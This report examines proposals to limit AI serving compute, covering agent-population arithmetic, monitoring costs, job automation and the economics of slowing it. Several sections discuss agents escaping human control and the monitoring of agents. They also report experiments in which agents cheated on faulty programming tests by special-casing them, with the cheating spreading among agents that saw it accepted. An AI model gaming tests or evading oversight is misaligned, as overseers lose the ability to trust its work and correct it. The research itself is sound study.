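# Limits on AI serving compute: claimed risk reductions and economic costs

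## What a limit on serving compute is, and who has proposed one

A limit on serving compute is a rule that restricts the computing power available for running AI models. Most proposals to restrain AI through its hardware instead limit training, the process that creates a model. A limit on training doesn't stop a developer from running a finished model for as many users as the available chips can serve. Some researchers and campaigners therefore want governments to restrict running models too. Their concerns range from runaway superintelligence to carbon emissions, and their proposed rules differ more than the phrase "compute cap" suggests.

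### Training, serving and the units that measure them

A large AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training is the search for good values for these parameters. In pre-training, the first stage, the developer's computers process an enormous amount of text and other data, adjusting the parameters a little at every step so that the model predicts the data better. Post-training then adjusts the parameters further, using example answers or trial and error on tasks that a program can score, until the model follows instructions and writes working code.

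Serving a model, which engineers mostly call inference, does not change its parameters. The model takes in a request and produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token requires a new pass through the parameters. Training is a one-time expense, but every request adds to the cost of serving, which rises with the number of users and the length of the model's output. An AI agent, a running copy of a model that pursues a task over many steps with little human direction, may produce tokens for hours.

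The line between training and serving is blurry in places. Developers also run their models in-house to generate training data and test ideas. The computation is the same as when they serve customers, but its purpose is to build the next model, so this work belongs with capabilities research and development. Since OpenAI introduced its o-series of models in 2024, developers have also got better results from an unchanged model by letting it work longer on each task, which uses more serving compute. This practice is called inference scaling. A serving limit would therefore affect the quality of AI work as well as the amount.

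A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on a computer, and is used to measure both training and serving compute. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that an average chatbot exchange takes about 8 × 10^14 FLOP, or roughly two per parameter per token, assuming 750 tokens and a model with half a trillion parameters. OpenAI was handling some 2.5 billion prompts a day, so on this estimate its chat service used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day, or close to 10^27 a year. Training a single leading model also took nearly 10^27 FLOP. The serving estimate is low because models that reason at length before answering produce far more than 750 tokens.

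FLOP measures an amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. Speed is usually expressed relative to Nvidia's H100, a chip made for AI data centers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, which lets a regulator express the combined speed of different chips as one number. At half that speed, one H100 would process the average chatbot exchange in under two seconds. A training rule naturally counts total FLOP because a training run ends, but serving has no end, so a serving rule has to measure speed, the number of chips, or FLOP over a given period.

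### Four forms of serving limit

A fixed ceiling sets a maximum amount of serving compute. If it covers all the serving in a country, it limits how many copies of a model can run there at once, but a ceiling applied to each AI system separately does not limit the number of systems.

A growth limit lets serving compute expand at a set pace. Rodriguez and Cox describe one in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which nations use tradable compute permits to hold growth to one doubling a year. That limit would still allow a roughly thousandfold increase in a decade.

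A tax on use sets a price and lets the market determine the quantity, so nobody knows in advance how much serving it will prevent. Whether it affects only serving depends on what the government taxes. The schemes that Bornstein and Bedi review include a "token tax" on AI output sold to users, which the economists Korinek and Lockwood suggested and which would fall only on serving. They also include a charge of $0.052 per kilowatt-hour on data centers' electricity, which would make training more expensive too.

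A halt to data-center construction acts at an earlier stage, by limiting the facilities that power and cool chips. It restricts both serving and training, because the same buildings can house both, and owners can still divide existing capacity as they choose. A developer short of chips might protect its training runs and make customers wait, or do the reverse. Total compute could still grow during a halt, because owners can replace old chips with faster ones in existing buildings.

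### The benchmark: MIRI's cap on training

A training-only cap is the baseline for judging what a serving limit adds. Proposals for an international cap date back at least to Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty that would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and other members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much more detailed draft agreement. MIRI is a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to lead to human extinction. Under its draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that stops the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

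The draft's core provisions are thresholds on training compute. It prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who check the code and the data, and runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. For existing models, the draft prohibits further training above 10^23 FLOP. These thresholds are low by industry standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by the middle of that year. MIRI's *Summary* adds that about 30 had passed 10^25 FLOP, the earliest of them GPT-4. By Bornstein and Bedi's figures, OpenAI's chat service would use the equivalent of MIRI's entire training allowance every twelve hours.

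All those existing models could keep running, and chip owners could sell as much access to them as they liked. Owners would still own their chips, but states would have to move any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities, where inspectors would make sure that nobody used it for forbidden training. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so smaller clusters could stay outside the system without much risk.

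Scher and colleagues would leave serving alone, partly because they want people to keep the benefits of the AI they already have. They also hope that more countries will join the agreement if they can keep using their chips under supervision. Finally, they argue that training is easier to police. With the methods of 2025, it needs far faster connections between chips than serving does, so an inspector could require slow cables in a data center and be fairly confident that no one was training a large model there. Finding out whether an existing model is doing something dangerous for its users is much harder, and controls on serving would have to be more invasive. Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to prevent the use of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so they aim only to prevent large modifications to them.

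These practical points rest on a judgment that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for serving them to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. Scher and colleagues say the rules must cover serving as well as training if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or one that could do a large part of AI research by itself. That condition looks much closer to being met than it did in August 2025. According to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed in July, those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. MIRI's draft remains a useful benchmark, but citing it as evidence that serving can safely stay unrestricted means relying on a judgment that Scher and colleagues expected to become outdated.

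The draft also contains provisions that could limit serving indirectly. One would let the governing council restrict the world's annual production of AI chips to replacements and a modest expansion, so that no country could stockpile chips, leave the agreement and race ahead. Another would restrict research into faster or more efficient AI chips. Where inspectors could not verify what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off. Any of these could limit serving as much as an explicit ceiling, so for a clean comparison, a training-only cap has to mean the FLOP thresholds alone, with no limits on chip production or on running permitted models.

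### Two proposals to limit serving

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, proposes limits on both training and serving. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), would cap training at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's threshold and more than anyone had used on a model at the time. To close a loophole, the rules in the essay's appendixes count the compute used to train a large model toward the total for any small model trained on its output. The chapter would cap the speed of serving at 10^20 FLOP/s. Regulators could adjust either limit later.

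At 990 trillion FLOP/s per chip, 10^20 FLOP/s is about 100,000 H100-equivalents. A system of that size could handle about 125,000 of Bornstein and Bedi's average chatbot exchanges every second, over four times the traffic they report for OpenAI. The ceiling applies to each AI system, by which Aguirre means a set of connected neural networks and other software, and does not limit how many separate systems a company or country may run. An owner of a million H100s could legally run ten unconnected systems at full speed.

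This fits Aguirre's aim of preventing a runaway to superintelligence. Compute is a rough proxy for capability, but regulators can measure it, and the most capable systems need huge amounts of it both in training and in operation. If only training were capped, developers could get around the ceiling by scaling inference. Aguirre concedes that compute ceilings, unless they are quite low, are unlikely to stop AI powerful enough to disrupt society, and he would leave much of that problem to strict legal liability and licensing. *Keep the Future Human* forecasts that AI tools would still be an enormous industry with the caps in place.

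A regulator would enforce the ceilings through the chips themselves. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key, which the regulator could use to license a small amount of computing at a time. When the license ran out, the chip would stop until it received a new one. The same keys could restrict which chips may connect to each other, limiting cluster size. Aguirre thinks only a handful of large companies would have to cooperate, because so few firms design and make the chips, though the ceilings would apply to ever smaller clusters as hardware improved. A government could also meter chips this way to cap the total amount of serving, instead of setting a ceiling per system.

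Bornstein, an independent researcher, and Bedi, of the University of Central Florida, would restrict serving and leave training free, the reverse of MIRI's arrangement. They consider a blanket cap on compute for AI development harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. They target serving because it brings in most of the revenue and causes a disproportionate share of the emissions. They want to cut those emissions, which they put at about 350 tons of carbon dioxide a day for OpenAI's prompts, and to help academics and small companies compete with the largest firms. They discuss safety mainly as a concern about a few firms holding too much power.

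They base their proposal on the cap-and-trade system for air pollution. Each year, a public body would give companies free allowances for the power they may use to serve models to consumers, and companies could trade the allowances or save them for later. A company's allowance is A = O × B × C, where O is its output in FLOP, B is a benchmark for power use per FLOP, and C is a correction factor, normally 1. If the company's hardware and software need E units of power per FLOP, it can serve F = A/E FLOP. A company that uses 20 percent less power per FLOP than the benchmark could therefore serve 25 percent more than its recorded output, or sell its spare allowances to a company that has run short.

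Despite the name, this arrangement contains no fixed cap on serving. Allowances follow output, so the total can rise as companies grow, and what the public body tightens over the years is the power per FLOP. Bornstein and Bedi do prove that companies would serve less than they otherwise would, within a simple model. A company gains from using more compute, x, at a diminishing rate, and pays a cost a for each unit. It maximizes −x^(−k) − ax, where k describes how quickly performance improves, and so it chooses

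x* = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)).

If allowances trade at a price b, every unit the company uses is also a unit it cannot sell, and the best choice becomes

x* = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)),

which is always smaller. With k = 1 and an allowance price three times the running cost, use falls by half.

That result depends on the price of allowances, which acts like a tax of b per unit, and not on the number of allowances. But the model takes the price as given and covers only one year. It therefore omits an opposing incentive in the scheme's own allocation rule, which lets a company that serves more now claim a larger free allowance later. The scheme would most likely make serving cleaner and perhaps somewhat more expensive, without guaranteeing anything about the total.

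### The political position in 2026

National politics in the United States has so far focused on the pace of AI development, while the restrictions that voters passed applied to data centers. *Pacing the Frontier*, whose 1,171 signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asks the government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. It does not ask for a limit on serving. One of the first detailed responses, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), would have companies devote a minimum share of their compute to outside customers, which is close to the opposite of a serving limit. On September 12 Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. President Trump dismissed the idea the next day, referring to China and saying that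 "whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive. On November 3, 10 states held 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters sided against data centers in all but one, according to Trapnell (2026) in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned them outright. Some of the votes in Illinois were only advisory. On the same day Texas elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, as Ruddock (2026) notes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US,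 and They Lost*. Voters were worried about water, electricity, land and noise. Such bans limit future serving compute in the towns that pass them, but only as a side effect, and developers can try to build elsewhere.

### Four claimed benefits

Advocates of serving limits claim four benefits beyond those for emissions and access. Fewer AI agents could run at the same time, so a large population of them would be less likely to escape human control. Companies would automate jobs more slowly. Governments and firms would still need human work, so people would keep more of the influence over them that they might otherwise lose bit by bit, a process known as gradual disempowerment. Criminals and hostile states would find it harder to misuse AI on a large scale. All four benefits depend on holding down the total amount of serving, which neither Aguirre's ceiling nor Bornstein and Bedi's allowances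 would reliably do. A cap on training alone would already deliver part of each benefit, because less capable models would be worse at acting as agents, replacing employees and helping people misuse them. Each claim should therefore be judged by how much of the harm comes from the number of copies running, once a training cap has limited what each copy can do.

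## Fewer AI agents running at once

An AI agent needs a steady supply of tokens to keep working, and chips can produce only so many tokens a second. Limiting the chips that serve models therefore limits how many agents can run at once. Estimating that number takes only simple arithmetic, but the inputs are uncertain and change quickly. It is harder to estimate how much running fewer agents would improve safety.

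### From chips to agents

The AI population, meaning the number of agents running at the same time, is the computing speed that the chips deliver divided by the speed that one agent needs:

population = (chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization) ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second per agent)

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is well below 100 percent because chips are idle much of the time until data arrives. Each token takes about two FLOP per parameter used, and many large models use only some of their parameters for each token.

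Suppose a government caps serving at one million H100-equivalents, each rated at 10^15 FLOP/s and running at 30 percent utilization. Suppose also that each agent produces 50 tokens per second at 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, which fits a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. The chips then supply 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s and each agent uses 10^13 FLOP/s, so 30 million agents can run at once. At 15 percent utilization, 15 million could run. At 30 percent utilization with the half-trillion-parameter model that Bornstein and Bedi assume, 6 million could run. For a given model, the cap fixes only the total number of tokens produced per second, which is 1.5 billion in the first case. The owners could also divide those tokens among 3 million agents working ten times as fast.

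The research group Epoch AI did a similar calculation for OpenAI in October 2025. It estimated that the company had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for serving and produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. That is enough to run 4.4 million agents at 50 tokens per second, or about nine per H100-equivalent, compared with 30 in the worked example. Epoch AI assumed a utilization of 5 to 30 percent and 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the example's inputs give a fairly high number of agents.

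Epoch AI then converted the tokens into human work. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute uses about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make OpenAI's output equal to the work of 80 million people. An estimate based on software tasks was lower, at 2.4 million to 24 million, because GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. The combined estimate was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It covers only tasks that AI could already do.

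*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the chips that manufacturers could build with the high-bandwidth memory shipped from 2025 through 2027. With the most capable models of October 2026, those chips could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Because agents can work nights and weekends, they would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents. The choice of model therefore changes the number of agents by a factor of at least 11, so a regulator who counts only chips can't estimate accurately how many agents are running.

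A cap of one million H100-equivalents would be severe. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million had been sold by the end of 2025 and that OpenAI used about 1.7 million. Much of the rest does work unrelated to agents, such as choosing posts and advertisements for social media. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the chips in operation. If agents earn more per chip than recommendation systems, owners short of compute will cut recommendations first. A moderate cap could then substantially reduce serving while barely reducing the number of agents.

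### How quickly a fixed cap loosens

Even a severe cap would weaken over time, because developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computation. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. For leading models, the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Some of that decline came from cheaper hardware and stronger competition, which would not help an owner whose total FLOP/s is capped. To exclude these effects, the paper looked at open-weight models, which many companies can serve and so must sell close to cost, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. It found that algorithmic efficiency improved about threefold a year.

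The table below applies that rate to the worked example. In the second column, the number of chips stays at one million H100-equivalents. In the third, it doubles every year, as Rodriguez and Cox propose. In the last, there is no limit, and the number grows about 3.3-fold a year, the rate since 2022 given in Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. All the agents in the table have the same ability as those at the start.

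| Years after the cap | Fixed cap | One doubling a year | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million | 30 million | 30 million |
| 1 | 90 million | 180 million | 300 million |
| 2 | 270 million | 1.1 billion | 2.9 billion |
| 3 | 810 million | 6.5 billion | 29 billion |

To hold the population at 30 million, the regulator would have to remove two-thirds of the permitted chips every year, leaving about 37,000 after three years. With a fixed cap, the population would still grow, but after three years it would be a thirty-sixth of what it would have been without the cap, and the gap would keep widening. This slower growth is valuable if society can adapt to more agents given time. If people lose control once the number of agents passes some threshold, a fixed cap only delays reaching it, in this example by a little over a year for each year that uncapped growth would have taken.

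The regulator's unit for counting chips can also loosen the cap. An H100-equivalent measures arithmetic speed, but agents on long tasks often depend more on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of counted compute could support about 1.8 times as many agents. Individual chips differ far more in how many agents they can serve. The benchmark introduced in Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads* reports results of 57.5 agents per Nvidia GB300 chip and 1.4 per older H200.

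The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100. The GB300 counts as roughly 2.4 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, which attributes about 40 percent of the world's AI computing speed to 3.4 million chips of the GB300 and its sister model. An owner who replaced H200s with GB300s could therefore run about 17 times as many agents under the same cap. This result comes from one kind of model and one set of speed targets, and the gap may be smaller for other models. The worked example's figure of 30 agents per H100-equivalent is about right for the GB300 but about 20 times too high for the H200. A regulator who wants to limit the number of agents would do better to rate chips by how many agents they can serve.

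A training cap would slow the rate at which efficiency gains loosen a serving cap. Gundlach and colleagues count better training data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's output, as part of algorithmic efficiency. Developers can use those methods only by training new models, and MIRI's thresholds would prohibit the larger training runs. Developers could still use better serving software. Nobody has measured how much of the threefold gain would remain under a training cap, but a serving cap should last longer with a strict training cap than without one.

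### Why a smaller population might be safer

The simplest argument for running fewer agents is that, if they came to pursue goals that nobody had given them, they would get less done before anyone noticed. Thirty million agents running nonstop work as many hours as about 126 million full-time employees. They could spend those hours finding security flaws, earning money, winning people over and setting up more copies of themselves. But Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams may do the same work twice, and that the second copy of an idea is mostly worthless. Halving the number of agents would then reduce their research progress by less than half.

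A government might hesitate to shut down a suspect model if hospitals and banks depended on it to function. With fewer agents available, more organizations would keep staff who could take over. But the difficulty of a shutdown depends on where the agents work, which a cap on chips doesn't control. A few thousand agents running a power grid would be harder to switch off than millions writing advertisements.

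The clearest argument for limiting the number of agents is that it could make human review practical. An agent running at 50 tokens per second produces 4.3 million tokens a day, which would take one person 18 working days to read at Epoch AI's estimate of the speed of human thought. Reviewing the output of 30 million agents would therefore take 540 million people, and checking even 1 percent of it would take 5.4 million. With 300,000 agents, the 1 percent check would take 54,000 people, which a large industry could manage. Getting down to that number would require a cap about a hundred times tighter than one million H100-equivalents, and the cap would have to keep tightening as efficiency improved.

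Developers can have AI models do most of the monitoring, but those models need chips too. If monitoring an agent takes a fraction m of the compute that the agent itself uses, a cap that would otherwise allow N agents allows N/(1 + m). A cap that would allow 30 million unmonitored agents allows about 27 million with light monitoring (m = 0.1), and 15 million if each monitor uses as much compute as its agent. A company under a binding cap can't add chips for its monitors, so they displace paying work. This gives the company a reason to monitor less, both for rogue agents and for misuse by customers. A regulator could exempt monitoring from the cap, but would then have to inspect what the chips were doing as well as count them.

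### How agents influence one another

Large populations might also be dangerous because agents copy or cooperate with each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested part of this idea in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code that recognizes the test and returns the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

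Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams of 4 and 16 that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33 percent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, stating that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. Lone agents that were given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents that weren't given it cheated in 4 of 68. In later rounds, 94 percent of agents that saw a teammate's cheat recorded as accepted also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

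Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the system didn't mark anything as accepted. Cheating reached 30 percent within three rounds of its first spread when the honest agents stayed silent, but only 12 percent when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. The cheating didn't carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

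This is good evidence that developers can't predict how a model will behave in a group by testing it alone, but weak evidence for limiting the total number of agents. When the record was empty, Vaid found 0 cheaters among 155 agents in teams of 7 and 2 among 159 in teams of 256. Team size by itself made almost no difference, while seeing what other agents had done and the choice of model both made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

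Larger groups have more chances to produce the first cheat. If each agent has a 1 percent chance of cheating unprompted, a group of 7 has a 7 percent chance of containing a cheater and a group of 256 has a 92 percent chance. Since a few hundred agents are enough to make a cheater likely, cutting a population from 30 million to 3 million would leave the chance near 100 percent. Developers could do more by limiting how many agents read the same record or, as Vaid advises, by marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

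Catching cheats did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Adding monitors may do little unless they also hide rejected work from other agents, which Vaid did not test. The experiments covered only programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Special-casing a faulty test is also very different from resisting human control, so any link between these results and a catastrophe remains a guess.

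### When a few agents are enough

If AI agents cause catastrophes independently of one another, capping their number works well only when each agent is already extremely safe. Suppose each agent has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. With N agents, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^N, or about Np when Np is small. If p is one in a billion, 30 million agents carry a risk of about 3 percent, and a cap that removes nine-tenths of them cuts it to 0.3 percent. If p is one in a million, catastrophe is almost certain with 30 million agents and still 95 percent likely with 3 million.

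The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because copies of a model share the same parameters and so tend to share the same flaws. If a model would turn against people in certain circumstances, many of its copies may do so together, and the main question is whether developers have built such a model. Running fewer copies then helps only if the model needs many of them to succeed.

A serving cap might not stop a very capable model from running in large numbers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of an earlier scenario from the AI Futures Project, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6 percent of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed. Together they could do as much thinking as 50 million people. If the government took away nine-tenths of the company's compute, the rest would still be enough to run them all.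 The forecast assumes large efficiency gains and specialized chips, and it may well be wrong. But anyone who expects superintelligence to need so little compute should put little faith in a serving cap and focus instead on preventing the model from being built.

The case for a cap seems stronger if the first dangerous models are only about as capable as people and need huge amounts of compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers it possible that the first human-level systems will cost more to run than human workers. Companies could then deploy only a few at first, and a serving cap would prolong this period, in which researchers could study them.

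### Fewer copies, more compute for each

Ord also explains that the number of agents a given set of chips can run depends on how much compute each task uses. If developers improve a model's performance by using 100 times as much compute on each task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, or the same number at a hundredth of the speed. In the worked example, the number of agents falls from 30 million to 300,000.

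The remaining agents would be considerably stronger. The original version of the paper, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Using 100 times as much compute per task improves performance about as much as using 25 times as much compute in pre-training, so inference scaling can also weaken a training cap. With 10,000 times as much compute per task, only 3,000 agents could run, but each would perform as if its developer had used about 600 times as much compute in pre-training. Ord warns that many inference-scaling methods stop improving performance well before that point. They work best on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. Still, OpenAI has demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much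 compute as its smallest reasoning model, o1-mini.

Companies have already been making this exchange. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer, even as a given level of performance got cheaper. If owners under a fixed cap used their efficiency gains the same way, the number of agents would grow more slowly than the table above suggests, and the agents would become more capable instead. If the extra compute went into longer reasoning, having fewer agents would not help reviewers, because the chips would produce just as many tokens.

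Under a cap on total compute, each owner would decide which work to give up and would probably keep the agents that earned the most, which might well be the strongest. The cap would not make strong agents more common than without it, but advocates who want to prevent very capable agents would also need a limit on compute per task or per system.

### Whose compute is it?

Unlike a limit on total compute, a per-agent limit requires a way to assign compute to each agent. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, gives four reasons to doubt that inference compute can measure an agent's danger. First, researchers know much less about how capability grows with inference compute than with training compute, and the relationship varies with the task, the model and the search method. Second, several operators may run the same agent in parallel, perhaps without knowing of each other, which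 raises the chance that one copy finds a harmful shortcut even though no single operator uses much compute. Third, an agent can store its results for another agent to use later, so it is unclear where one run ends and the next begins. Fourth, some agents keep learning as they work, so inference and training are no longer separate.

These objections are a serious problem for a ceiling on each AI system, such as Aguirre's. A company could divide a large job among systems that exchange stored results, and a regulator would have to decide whether they counted as one system. Ord argues that a threshold on training compute identifies dangerous models, whereas one that includes inference depends on how somebody uses the model, which is harder to police. A cap on a country's total serving compute avoids both objections, but it would treat a translation service and an autonomous hacker alike.

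Osogami would limit how long an agent may act without human involvement. In the simplest version, a regulator could allow T actions in a row if experience shows that sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk, and so extend the limit step by step. A population cap does not limit how long each agent acts alone, which could be months whether there are 3 million agents or 30 million. Osogami's limit would have little effect without a rule covering agents that stop when they reach it and hand their unfinished work to a fresh copy.

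Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, would instead measure how rigidly an agent holds to its preferences, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues a goal. They propose measuring these traits from the model's internal activity with simple statistical probes, and reducing any that exceed a legal limit. If it worked, governments could restrict the riskiest agents without limiting ordinary serving. Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested the method across different agents and fields, and a regulator would need access to the internal activity of every model, including open-weight models on private machines.

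## Slower automation of jobs

With fewer AI agents running, companies would replace employees more slowly. But if a serving limit only delays automation, just as many jobs eventually disappear, so the limit protects workers only if faster automation hurts them more.

### Why speed matters

The share of workers unemployed because of automation is roughly the share who lose their jobs to it each year multiplied by the number of years they spend searching for new ones. If a search takes six months and 2 percent of workers lose their jobs to AI each year, about 1 percent are unemployed for that reason at any time. If 10 percent lose their jobs each year, the unemployed share rises to about 5 percent.

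Slower automation keeps unemployment lower at any given time, but that is an incomplete argument for slowing down. If AI eventually displaces 20 percent of workers, the slower pace means ten years with 1 percent unemployed, and the faster pace means two years with 5 percent. The total time people spend out of work is the same. The faster pace does extra harm only if it makes each person's unemployment longer or more painful, or if a high unemployment rate itself causes problems.

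Faster automation probably makes unemployment last longer, because more people compete for the same vacancies. If the average job search grows from six months to a year, faster automation leaves 10 percent of workers unemployed instead of 5 percent. Slower automation also lets employers shrink their workforces by not replacing people who leave or retire, and gives students time to choose other careers.

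### The economic theory of slowing down

Lehr and Restrepo (2023), in *Optimal Gradualism*, study workers whose jobs a new technology can do more cheaply. In their model, these workers' wages fall as the technology improves, and they move to other jobs at a slow, steady rate. Everyone gains in the long run, but those still in the affected jobs lose in the meantime. Lehr and Restrepo assume that the government can't tell who is poor because of technology, so it can't target aid at displaced workers, but it can help them by taxing the technology, which keeps their wages higher.

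The best tax rate at a given moment is a sum over all groups of workers:

tax rate = Σ (W ÷ M) × (v − 1) × e

W is a group's total wages, M is spending on the technology, and v is the value to society of giving the group an extra dollar, compared with giving it to the average person. The term e is the percentage by which the group's wage falls when use of the technology rises by 1 percent. The tax is high when the technology sharply cuts the wages of people who badly need the money, and it drops to zero as they find other work.

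Lehr and Restrepo apply this formula to the automation of clerical, sales, production and transport jobs in the United States since the mid-1980s. They estimate that only 2.7 percent of affected workers moved to unaffected jobs each year. At that rate, half would not have moved after 26 years. The best tax was 10 to 12.5 percent in the first decade and then declined. It would have reduced the affected workers' welfare loss from between 6 and 8 percent to less than 2 percent, while lowering other workers' welfare by 1 to 2 percentage points.

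When Lehr and Restrepo modeled halving the pace of technological progress, with no tax, overall welfare fell by 0.2 percent. A small tax deters only uses that were barely worthwhile, so it reduces output only slightly, and the government can distribute the revenue. Slower progress makes every use of the technology more expensive and raises no revenue.

A training cap holds back the technology, while a serving cap leaves existing models as good as they were but makes their use scarce, which raises the price much as a tax would. The extra money goes to the government if it sells the serving permits, or to the companies that receive them if it gives them away. Lehr and Restrepo's result therefore favors a serving cap over a training cap for protecting workers, provided the public gets the revenue and the cap applies mainly to AI that replaces people.

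In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue that slowing automation can be justified even without concern for inequality. In their model, displaced workers take time to move to new jobs and cannot borrow enough to get by until then. A company deciding whether to automate compares present costs with future profits at the market interest rate, but ignores that automating cuts workers' incomes when they most need cash. Companies therefore automate too fast, and a tax combined with help for job seekers can leave displaced workers better off without making others worse off.

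Beraja and Zorzi tested this idea in a more detailed model of the American economy, in which the government gives no weight to equality for its own sake. The best tax starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, the transition takes 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gain 0.80 percent in welfare, measured as an equivalent change in their consumption. Other workers lose 0.19 percent and new generations lose 0.08 percent, for an overall gain of 0.20 percent. The government would have to pay the average displaced worker about $20,000 in wage supplements to help them as much. Their 2022 working paper had put the overall gain at 4 percent, 20 times as high, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on modeling choices.

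Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, also arrive at a small tax, but for a different reason. They assume that a government can tax people according to their income but not their type of job. Taxing robots then raises low earners' pay before income tax, which redistributes money with less damage to the incentive to work. To calculate the tax, they need to know how robots change wages across the income distribution, but not how robots and people share tasks. Their April 2022 draft uses earlier estimates for American industry and gives a tax of 3.78 to 6.42 percent. The published version gives 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*. The best tax may even fall as automation spreads and inequality grows, because each additional robot then has less effect on wages. An earlier version of Costinot and Werning's paper also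 proves that technological progress is always welcome in their model, even when a government has few ways to redistribute the gains.

All three papers support slowing automation a little, and none supports stopping it. But their data cover robots and the automation of routine work, which spread over decades. AI could affect many more workers within a few years, which would strengthen the arguments for both a tax and ordinary income support. Lehr and Restrepo find broad aid inefficient partly because few of the people who could claim it have lost work to machines. That objection would be weaker if a large part of the workforce had lost work this way.

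### Three scenarios for 2030

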